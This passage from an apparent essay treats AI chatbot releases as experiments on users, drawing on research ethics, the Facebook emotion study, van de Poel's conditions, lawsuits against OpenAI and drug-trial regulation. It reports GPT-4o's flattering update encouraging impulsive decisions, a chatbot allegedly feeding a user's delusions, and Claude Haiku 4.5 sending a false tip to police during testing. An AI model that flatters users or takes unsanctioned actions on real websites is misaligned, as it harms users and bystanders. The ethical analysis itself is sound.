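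Their definition of an experiment was close to a metaphor when applied to dioxin in weedkiller, but it describes the iterative deployment of ChatGPT almost literally. OpenAI writes down the risks it expects, runs classifiers over the conversations, employs researchers to study the results, and publishes some of those results.

Krohn and Weyer thought such experiments were unavoidable in a technological society, and that society would have to negotiate the conditions for them. Van de Poel similarly says that introducing a new technology is in fact an experiment, whatever anyone calls it. He proposes experimenting deliberately and responsibly, and lists ethical conditions for doing so.

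A defender of AI companies can reply that every new product teaches its maker something, so by this reasoning the first iPhone was an experiment too. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, accepts this. It calls the spread of smartphones one of the biggest social experiments in history, and asks why people demand a decade of trials for a cancer drug but almost none for a phone. Calling a release an experiment is therefore not enough to condemn it, since most commercial products could be condemned the same way. But Apple did not justify selling phones by what it would learn from buyers. A developer that defends early release by saying that only real use can reveal a system's faults is describing its users as a source of evidence about those faults.

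### Taylor's argument

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Linnet Taylor argues that technology companies, including AI companies, now experiment on people constantly without checks comparable to those in medicine. After the Nazi doctors' experiments and the US Public Health Service's four-decade Tuskegee syphilis study, bioethicists wrote codes to protect research subjects, notably the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979.

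She traces the habit to software companies, which stopped finishing programs before selling them and began to offer a "continual beta", a version permanently under test. Their business came to depend on watching people use it. Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and African mobile operators that offered their customers to firms wanting to test financial products. She calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Its harms so far include students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. Current regulation leaves much of the responsibility for safety with individual users, although in her view they are the subjects of the experiment.

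In one of Taylor's examples, a refugee who must use a new payment system to eat is the subject of a designed test and can hardly refuse. In another, students cheat with ChatGPT, but its maker did not plan that use, and the people worst affected may be teachers who never used the product. Taylor argues that experiments no longer have a single, visible group of subjects, and she wants regulators to widen the definition of an experiment to include digital and data-driven testing. That would cover the teachers, but it would also make it hard to say whose agreement a developer should have sought.

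She also writes that generative AI has "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms". That is too strong for the largest developers in 2026. OpenAI, for example, has a safety committee and written thresholds, though the company still judges itself. In medicine, a researcher normally needs permission to test something on people from a review board with no stake in the result.

### What American law counts as research

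The main American rules on research with human beings, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that a federal agency carries out or pays for. They define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if a researcher gathers information about them by intervening in their life or interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information. Research on human subjects normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the risks and the arrangements for consent. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds the trials.

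Most AI releases fall outside the Common Rule because companies fund them with their own money. Many would fall outside it anyway because of their purpose, since a company that watches its users to fix its own product can say it isn't seeking general knowledge. Hospitals draw a similar line. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, an article that compares company A/B tests with medical trials, evaluating a small change in ordinary care may be regarded as quality improvement rather than research, even if patients are assigned at random.

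The argument from purpose is weaker for iterative deployment than for most software. OpenAI publishes findings about how language models behave, and it says the lessons of each release will help make later, much more powerful systems safe. That sounds much like generalisable knowledge. But the argument from funding still holds, and it is enough to keep the company outside the rules.

So whether the law covers a study depends on who pays for it and why, and the risk to participants affects only how strictly a board treats the studies that are covered. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says that social media companies run A/B tests without asking for consent, and usually without telling anyone, and that participants have no protections. It adds that the risk is usually minimal because most of these tests compare two versions of a message.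 Replacing a model that somebody confides in every evening is a larger intervention, but the law treats it the same way.

### The Facebook study

The best-known dispute over a company's experiment on its users concerned Facebook. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes the study and the argument that followed. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on a user's page, for 689,003 people. A program identified posts containing positive or negative words and hid some of them at random. The researchers, one from Facebook and two from universities, analysed about three million of these users' own posts to see whether emotions spread through text alone. They found that emotions do spread this way, though the effect was very small.

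The journal *PNAS* published the results in June 2014, and many people were furious. *The Atlantic* called the study a "secret mood manipulation experiment". None of the users knew they were in it. Facebook's terms of service mentioned research to improve the site, but legal experts disagreed about whether that covered this study. Either way, agreeing to a long contract is a poor substitute for being told about an experiment. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

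The researchers replied that they had added nothing to anyone's feed and had hidden only a small share of posts, which users could still find on their friends' own pages. They also pointed out that Facebook always filters the feed. At the time, it chose about 300 items for each user from an average of 1,500, using methods it continually tested and changed. Some commentators concluded that anyone troubled by the study should be more troubled by Facebook's routine filtering.

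Facebook's study had every feature of an experiment, including a comparison group and a measured outcome, but it changed very little for any one person. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached hundreds of millions of people and encouraged some of them in impulsive decisions. If experiments are judged by how much harm they do, the update was much worse. The Facebook study drew outrage partly because the researchers published it, and a company that learned from the episode might well decide to stop publishing.

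### Accepting the change but not the test

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, thinks much of the anger at such studies is inconsistent. She argues that people object to comparing two policies even if they would have accepted either policy for everyone without a test. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*.

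In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters. Some read that the director has the safety rules printed on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director puts the rules on posters. The rest read that the director assigns patients at random to one method or the other, and some versions added that everyone will later get whichever saves more lives. Each participant rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). On average, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

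The researchers then tried other subjects. The table gives the share of participants who rated each decision inappropriate.

| Subject of the decision | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Random comparison of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of driverless cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Relief of extreme poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
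| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Participants also explained their ratings, and the researchers sorted these comments in four of the studies. In those four, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although the director or doctor in those stories had not asked anybody either. Health professionals showed the same pattern as the public.

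Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, that people may object to an experiment because they dislike one of the policies it compares. If 30 per cent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 per cent, but an experiment that assigns one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The figures in the table are consistent with this. For retirement plans, objections to the two policies add up to 38.8 per cent, slightly more than the 36.8 per cent who objected to the comparison. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they re-analysed.

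In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) answered by asking each of 1,955 new participants to judge both policies and the experiment. About 24 per cent objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert explanation cannot account for. In four of the five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. Yet 37 per cent thought the experiment was the best of the three options, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

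Later work found that the subject of the trial and the wording of the survey matter. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 per cent rated the trial below both alternatives. They were least averse to trials of new COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because doctors clearly did not yet know what worked. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Nina Mazar and two colleagues ran seven studies that varied the wording and drew participants from several countries, and found the aversion only in the one that copied Meyer's original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the longer questionnaires might have made participants less attentive. These findings suggest that a sizeable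 minority objects to some comparisons only because they are experiments, and that nobody can yet predict which ones.

This research gives AI companies an answer to people who would accept an untested update but object on learning that half the users had kept the old version, though not to Taylor, who objects to the untested update itself. Meyer and colleagues say it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. They also chose policies that most people found harmless, so their findings may not apply to a model that the company's own testers have doubts about.

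Meyer's work implies that companies should run more comparisons. She cites the publisher Pearson, which drew public criticism for giving some students software with encouraging messages and others the same software without them. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, few people would have complained, and nobody would have discovered that this was a mistake.

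### The cost of having no comparison group

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, calculated that this came to over a million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI published estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment at the same time.

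These numbers cannot show whether ChatGPT does harm. It may push some people towards a crisis. People already in a crisis may turn to it because it is available at three in the morning, and some of them may be safer as a result. The 0.15 per cent figure is compatible with all of these happening at once. Separating these effects would require knowing how similar people fared without ChatGPT, or with a different version of it.

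OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that the replies improved, but OpenAI did not report measuring whether the people who received them did any better. Outsiders cannot simply watch whether the weekly rate falls, because OpenAI warns that it may change its methods and that later figures may not be comparable.

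In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 volunteers to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. After four weeks, those assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute such differences to the kind of conversation. They could not isolate the effects of heavy use, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

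A study of that size is no use for rare crises. If 0.15 per cent of people show signs of suicidal planning in a week, 981 volunteers would include one or two of them. The number needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Let p1 be the weekly rate among people with the old version and p2 the rate among people with the new one. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Each group then needs about

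n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

people, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to those two chances. The size of the difference appears squared at the bottom of the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Weekly rate, old version | Weekly rate, new version | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.20% | 24,000 |
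| 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |
| 0.10% | 0.101% | 158 million |

No drug company could enrol 1.6 million people in each half of a trial, but a firm with a billion users could fill both groups with about a third of one per cent of them. The difference is also worth detecting, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent would mean 100,000 more of those users in distress every week.

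In practice the groups would have to be larger. OpenAI says its detection system must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose half of the 0.10 per cent are false alarms, and the new version raises the number of real cases by a tenth. The measured rate then rises only to 0.105 per cent, and each group needs about 6.4 million people, which is still possible for a very large firm. It would be worse if the new version changed how people write, because the detector might then catch a different share of real cases in each group.

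The company would also need to set its rule for stopping the trial before the trial starts. If it tests each week's results separately at the 5 per cent level, it has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks, even if the two versions are equally safe. A manager who wants to keep the new version could then dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. A stricter threshold, written down in advance, would make this harder.

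Such a trial can only compare one version of a chatbot with another. People who don't use chatbots leave no conversations to scan, so finding out whether chatbots cause crises at all would require following users and non-users through surveys or medical records. But a developer deciding whether to release an update needs the comparison between versions, and can already make it, since companies use A/B tests to find out which version brings people back. If the new version raised the rate from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent, a week's trial on 1.6 million people would add about 160 cases of distress, while a week of general release to a billion would add 100,000.

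## Consent, protection from harm and fairness to those affected

A trial on 1.6 million people could show whether an update sends more users into crisis, and it would distress far fewer of them than a general release. But it would still put people at risk to learn something, and most of them would not know. Medical researchers must meet certain conditions before they put people at risk for research. Ibo van de Poel has adapted those conditions to new technologies, and they can also be applied to a chatbot.

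### Sixteen conditions

Van de Poel started from three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the American Common Rule and the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy, and justice), then rewrote them for technologies whose risks nobody can list in advance. Under the Nuremberg Code, for example, researchers should avoid experiments that may kill or disable. Van de Poel asks only that experimenters contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, because nobody can promise more with a new technology. He also drops the usual requirement that benefits outweigh risks, since nobody can weigh unknown risks, and requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit to society.

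The table applies his conditions to the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users and is one of the best-documented general releases of a chatbot.

| Principle | Condition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Try all other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first | Unmet | OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had built one in 2022 |
| Avoiding harm | 2. Monitor the effects while protecting privacy | Partly met | Staff noticed the flattery within days, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress |
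| Avoiding harm | 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | Met | OpenAI began a full rollback four days after the release began |
| Avoiding harm | 4. Contain the risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly met | OpenAI could withdraw the model, but had released it to people in crisis along with everyone else |
| Avoiding harm | 5. Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | Partly met | A small A/B test came first, but the full release then took two days |
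| Avoiding harm | 6. Stay flexible and avoid locking people in | Partly met | OpenAI could restore an older version, but some users grow emotionally attached to ChatGPT |
| Avoiding harm | 7. Do not weaken people's ability to cope with surprises | Probably unmet | In experiments, people trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again |
| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect benefits to society | Met | ChatGPT is useful to a great many people, and trial users preferred the update |
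| Doing good | 9. Make clear who runs, monitors and stops the experiment | Partly met | OpenAI's managers could launch and withdraw the model, but no outsider had a defined role |
| Autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects | Unmet | Only afterwards did OpenAI promise to describe the known limitations of small updates |
| Autonomy | 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies | Unmet | OpenAI made the decision alone |
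| Autonomy | 12. Let subjects influence the experiment | Partly met | Complaints helped bring about the rollback, but users had no say in the launch |
| Autonomy | 13. Let subjects withdraw | Partly met | Users could leave ChatGPT, but could not keep the previous version of its default model |
| Justice | 14. Exclude vulnerable people, protect them more, or make sure they particularly benefit | Unmet | OpenAI did not yet estimate users' ages or look for signs of psychological distress |
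| Justice | 15. Share the hazards and benefits fairly | Unmet | OpenAI gained from heavier use, while the worst risks fell on a small number of fragile users |
| Justice | 16. Make sure harm is reversible, or compensate for it | Unmet | A rollback cannot undo a crisis, and people who blame ChatGPT for one have had to sue |

Van de Poel says the conditions are obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he expects people to revise them with experience, so he would not want anyone to add up the verdicts. Still, OpenAI did best on the conditions that a rollback helps to satisfy, and it met none of the three about justice. Anyone who thinks the update was acceptable has to name the stronger reason, and the fact that trial users liked it is unlikely to qualify.

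A release in late 2026 would do better on some points. Developers can now replay old conversations with a new model before launching it, which helps with the first condition, and OpenAI treats minors separately, which helps with the fourteenth. People who are harmed still have to go to court to get compensation.

### What users agree to

Martin and Schinzinger, whose textbook called engineering a social experiment, wanted engineers to obtain informed consent from the people affected. Van de Poel thinks this is usually impossible. Engineers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. The information a sensible person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet.

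Martin and Schinzinger tried to avoid the first difficulty by letting a group of people with similar interests and exposure to risk consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel replies that it is unclear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, each member has a veto again. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still informed consent.

These objections are strong for a nuclear plant, because a meltdown affects everyone in the area. They are weaker for users of a chatbot. OpenAI could ask each user for consent within ChatGPT. One person's refusal wouldn't block a new version for everyone else, because the company could leave that person on the old one, though it would have to run both models for a while. Only the objection about missing information still largely applies, and a developer can at least tell people that a version is new, what has changed and what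 staff have not tested. The opt-in trial stage that OpenAI planned after the flattery episode would come close to this.

Most users have only accepted terms of service. ChatGPT users, for example, agree to general terms and are not asked again when the system is updated. A patient who joins a drug trial, by contrast, learns the purpose and known risks of one study and can leave it without losing ordinary care. Users who dislike an update can also leave, but that may get harder. Linnet Taylor noted in Issues in Science and Technology that companies are already building generative AI into the foundations of applications that people would struggle to avoid.

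Unlike research codes, terms of service can also place responsibility on the person being tested. The Nuremberg Code requires whoever runs an experiment to make sure that the subject's consent is good enough, and under the Declaration of Helsinki a doctor remains responsible for a patient's health even after the patient has consented. In November 2025 OpenAI used its terms to shift responsibility onto a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, arguing in court that he had broken its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the company's response "disturbing" and was amazed by this argument.

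A rule against misuse may be fair between a company and an adult who sets out to abuse its product, but it is useless as protection for a suicidal teenager, because the people who break it are the ones who most need protecting.

### Children and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later told it about his suicidal thoughts, and died in April 2025, about two weeks before the flattering update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology to stop conversations about self-harm. They also accuse the company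 of rushing the release of GPT-4o in 2024 at the expense of safety.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that his parents' complaint included selected portions of his chats that need more context. Both sides could be right about the transcripts, since ChatGPT could have urged him to seek help many times and still have given a few terrible replies. It is much harder to establish whether those replies led to his death.

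The case was still open in December 2026, as part of a much larger dispute. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court had ordered that twelve cases, including this one, be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases by July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

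In medical research, a parent must normally give permission for a child to take part, and that permission is worth little if the parent has been misled. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states focus particularly on what the company told parents, and cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app as part of a façade of safety. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. If the states are right, parents who let a teenager use ChatGPT did not give informed permission.

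Besides money, the Raines want OpenAI to verify every user's age, require parental consent and controls for minors, and automatically end any conversation about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI has done some of this. It introduced parental controls, and in January 2026 it announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In August it launched a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. OpenAI places people in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

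Estimating ages spares most adults from proving theirs, but the system will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose that a tenth of 100 million accounts belong to minors, and that the system correctly identifies 90 per cent of them but misclassifies 5 per cent of adults. It would miss a million minors and put 4.5 million adults into the teenagers' version, where they would be a third of that version's users. OpenAI could lower the threshold for classifying someone as a minor, which would catch more minors but also misclassify more adults.

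ChatGPT's age prediction system considers how old an account is, when and how its owner uses it, and any stated age. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* reports that OpenAI expected live use to show which of these signals improve accuracy. The company is therefore also developing its protection for children by iterative deployment, and teenagers whom the system fails to identify bear the risk while it is being improved. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that the protections are no guarantee and that parents can monitor only some of what their children do.

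Even a perfect age check would fail to protect many of the people at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five of the suits as wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Van de Poel's condition about vulnerable subjects has to cover adults who are losing touch with reality, who are harder to identify than teenagers and may not want protection.

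### Bystanders

Users have at least accepted a contract, but Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, had no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded dozens more, most of them children. Families of the victims accuse OpenAI of negligence, saying it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The families filed 30 further suits in September alleging that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to a *Guardian* report posted by Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents victims.

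OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss another claim, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the families are right about the flag.

Protecting bystanders can reduce users' privacy. A company that reports every alarming conversation to the police will report novelists, frightened people and many others who would never hurt anyone. Van de Poel combines monitoring and privacy in a single condition, but does not say how much of one to give up for the other. Requiring human review and a high threshold before any report would help, and users should know in advance that their conversations may be reported.

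Developers can also affect outsiders before a release, or without one. During testing in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported in October that the tip had ended up as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

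The harm in Philadelphia was probably very small, though a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. On consent, the case is worse than most public releases because the police had not signed up for anything, did not know a test was under way and could not withdraw from it. Anthropic could also have avoided the risk fairly easily by having another model imitate the websites, as OpenAI did with software tools in its simulations, although it might have learned somewhat less that way.

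American courts may soon have to consider this kind of complaint. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

### Approval by the public

No developer can get consent from everyone a chatbot might affect through someone else's use of it. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. He recognizes that a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own convenience, and relies on his other conditions to prevent this. Under these, even a release that a parliament had approved would have to let people withdraw, protect the vulnerable and compensate those it injured.

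In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström applies similar reasoning to a risk that falls on everyone. He starts with a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the passengers whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thought that Altman faced a comparable choice over GPT-5, with unknown odds and eight billion people at risk, but that Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked them.

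Häggström agrees that informed consent in the medical sense cannot work on this scale. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affects many people, and the technical progress that made the world richer would stop. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is wrong to call an arrangement informed consent when individuals cannot opt out. Häggström still thinks companies need the public's consent, given collectively through elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaigns and voters understand it. He sees nothing of the kind at present. He would want such consent even if there were no danger of extinction, because the companies' plans would transform work and most of society.

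Häggström's standard is demanding because few elections have been decided by voters' views on a single technology, and national elections leave out most of the people affected. One of the families now suing OpenAI in San Francisco lives in Rabieh, Lebanon, where 15-year-old Mathias Habib had been using ChatGPT before he died, and an American vote could not have given consent for him. Häggström wants regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon after.

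### How much risk is tolerable

Häggström accepts that some risks are small enough to take. Crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war, and people rightly cross anyway. He would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 1 in 10^30. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000, which he considers a lot of deaths for one technical product. He takes this number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives strange results in other cases, and philosophers still disagree about how to handle them.

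The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that everyone state a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own is 2 per cent, because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

He also warns developers against applying such a number to each release separately, because the risks accumulate, as in the example of twelve launches. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent would mean limiting the risk of each to about 0.06 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,700. Companies releasing models would have to share this allowance, and nobody has the authority to divide it among them.

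Much of the dispute is about the size of the risk. Häggström gives reasons to think the danger is real, but he does not derive his double-digit estimate and admits that others can contest it. Someone who puts the risk of a particular release at one in a billion could accept his principles and still approve the release. He answers that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy, and that their current tests cannot show this. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a catastrophe, but as with GPT-2, a single outcome is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

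### The case for releasing without permission

Waiting for consent can hurt people too. Every week spent seeking permission for the GPT-5 update that improved replies to difficult conversations would have left people in distress with a worse version. Delay would also leave people with a worse model when the new one is better at spotting a dangerous drug interaction or explaining a legal notice to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The Declaration of Helsinki reflects a version of this argument by letting doctors try an unproven treatment when no proven one is available, though they must still get the patient's consent.

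Adults may also choose risks for themselves. OpenAI presents age prediction partly as a way to "treat adults like adults", and most adults who ask a chatbot for tax advice know that it can be wrong. A developer that shielded everyone from anything that could upset a fragile person would make its product worse for nearly all users, who have not asked for the protection. This is a strong argument for letting people choose a new model. It is weaker when a company replaces the old model without asking, or when the model is distorting the user's judgement, and it does not apply to bystanders like Suzanne Adams.

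Someone who doubts that consent is practical may prefer to let companies release systems freely and make them pay for any harm they cause. Nobody then has to predict the harm, and a company that expects to pay will test more carefully. Strict product liability suits this approach well because the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A developer that loses on this ground would have to compensate users for harm from defects it did not know about, even if only live use could have revealed them.

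Paying people afterwards could also correct an unfair distribution of gains and risks. Participants in a drug trial take risks largely for the sake of future patients. In return, the Declaration of Helsinki calls for benefits that include treatment and compensation if the trial harms them, and access to the drug afterwards if it works. Early users of a chatbot get to use the product, which is often valuable to them. Later users get a version that the developer has corrected after early users bore the risks, and the developer gets revenue, data and a lead over its rivals. Bystanders and bereaved families get nothing unless somebody pays them.

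Courts are slow to compensate people harmed by AI systems. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the litigation may last for years. OpenAI has already released several replacements for the model he used. Money can also make up for a mistake on a tax return, but not for a child's death, and the kind of catastrophe Häggström fears would leave nobody to compensate.

Causation is harder still to prove, because an American plaintiff generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. In the earlier example, an update raises the weekly share of users in crisis from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent. Of a billion users, 1.1 million would then be in crisis, including 100,000 who would not have been without the update. Each of the 1.1 million could show only a one-in-eleven chance that the update was the cause. If they had no other evidence, all of them would lose, and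 the company would pay nothing for the 100,000 crises it had caused. A typical plaintiff could win on statistics alone only if the update more than doubled the rate.

Transcripts can help prove some individual claims, which is why both sides in the Raine case argue over them. They help most when a chatbot has written something plainly harmful and least when the harm comes from months of slightly too much agreement. In such cases, a fund could pay everyone affected a share of the full amount equal to the chance that the update was responsible, here one eleventh. Setting that share would require knowing the crisis rates with and without the update, and only the developer has the data and the users to measure them.

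## Comparison with staged drug trials

Drug companies once had a similar freedom to decide what to measure. Under a 1906 American law, officials could act against a bad medicine already on sale, but companies did not need permission to start selling a new one. In 1937 a manufacturer put the drug sulfanilamide into a poisonous solvent that it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to show that new drugs worked. This history comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper on what AI regulators could learn from medicine.

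People who want AI regulated like drugs often ask for "an FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. Drug trials look at first glance like a stricter version of a staged release, because both widen access step by step.

### How a drug reaches the public

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the company must then send the agency its animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial on people. The FDA has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the researchers are unqualified, or if the information for volunteers is misleading. It rarely does this and more often asks for improvements.

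Trials on people then run in three phases. The table gives success rates from the FDA and from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis of drug programmes between 2014 and 2023 by the pharmaceutical data company Norstella.

| Stage | People | Usual length | Main purpose | Succeed (FDA) | Succeed (Norstella) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | 70% | 47% |
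| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Get early evidence of benefit and more on side effects | 33% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find less common side effects | 25–30% | 55% |
| Approval | None | Varies | Weigh benefits against risks | Not given | 92% |

Multiplying Norstella's four rates gives 6.7 per cent, so about one in fifteen drugs that enter Phase 1 reaches the market. The FDA's figures put more of the failures in Phase 3 but give a similar overall rate. Some of the failed drugs were dangerous and many did not work, but companies also abandon drugs that would not sell.

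The FDA continues to monitor a drug after approving it. This post-market surveillance relies mainly on reports of harm from doctors, patients and companies. The agency can ask for further trials with several thousand patients (Phase 4), change the warnings on the label, or have the drug taken off the market.

### Who watches a trial

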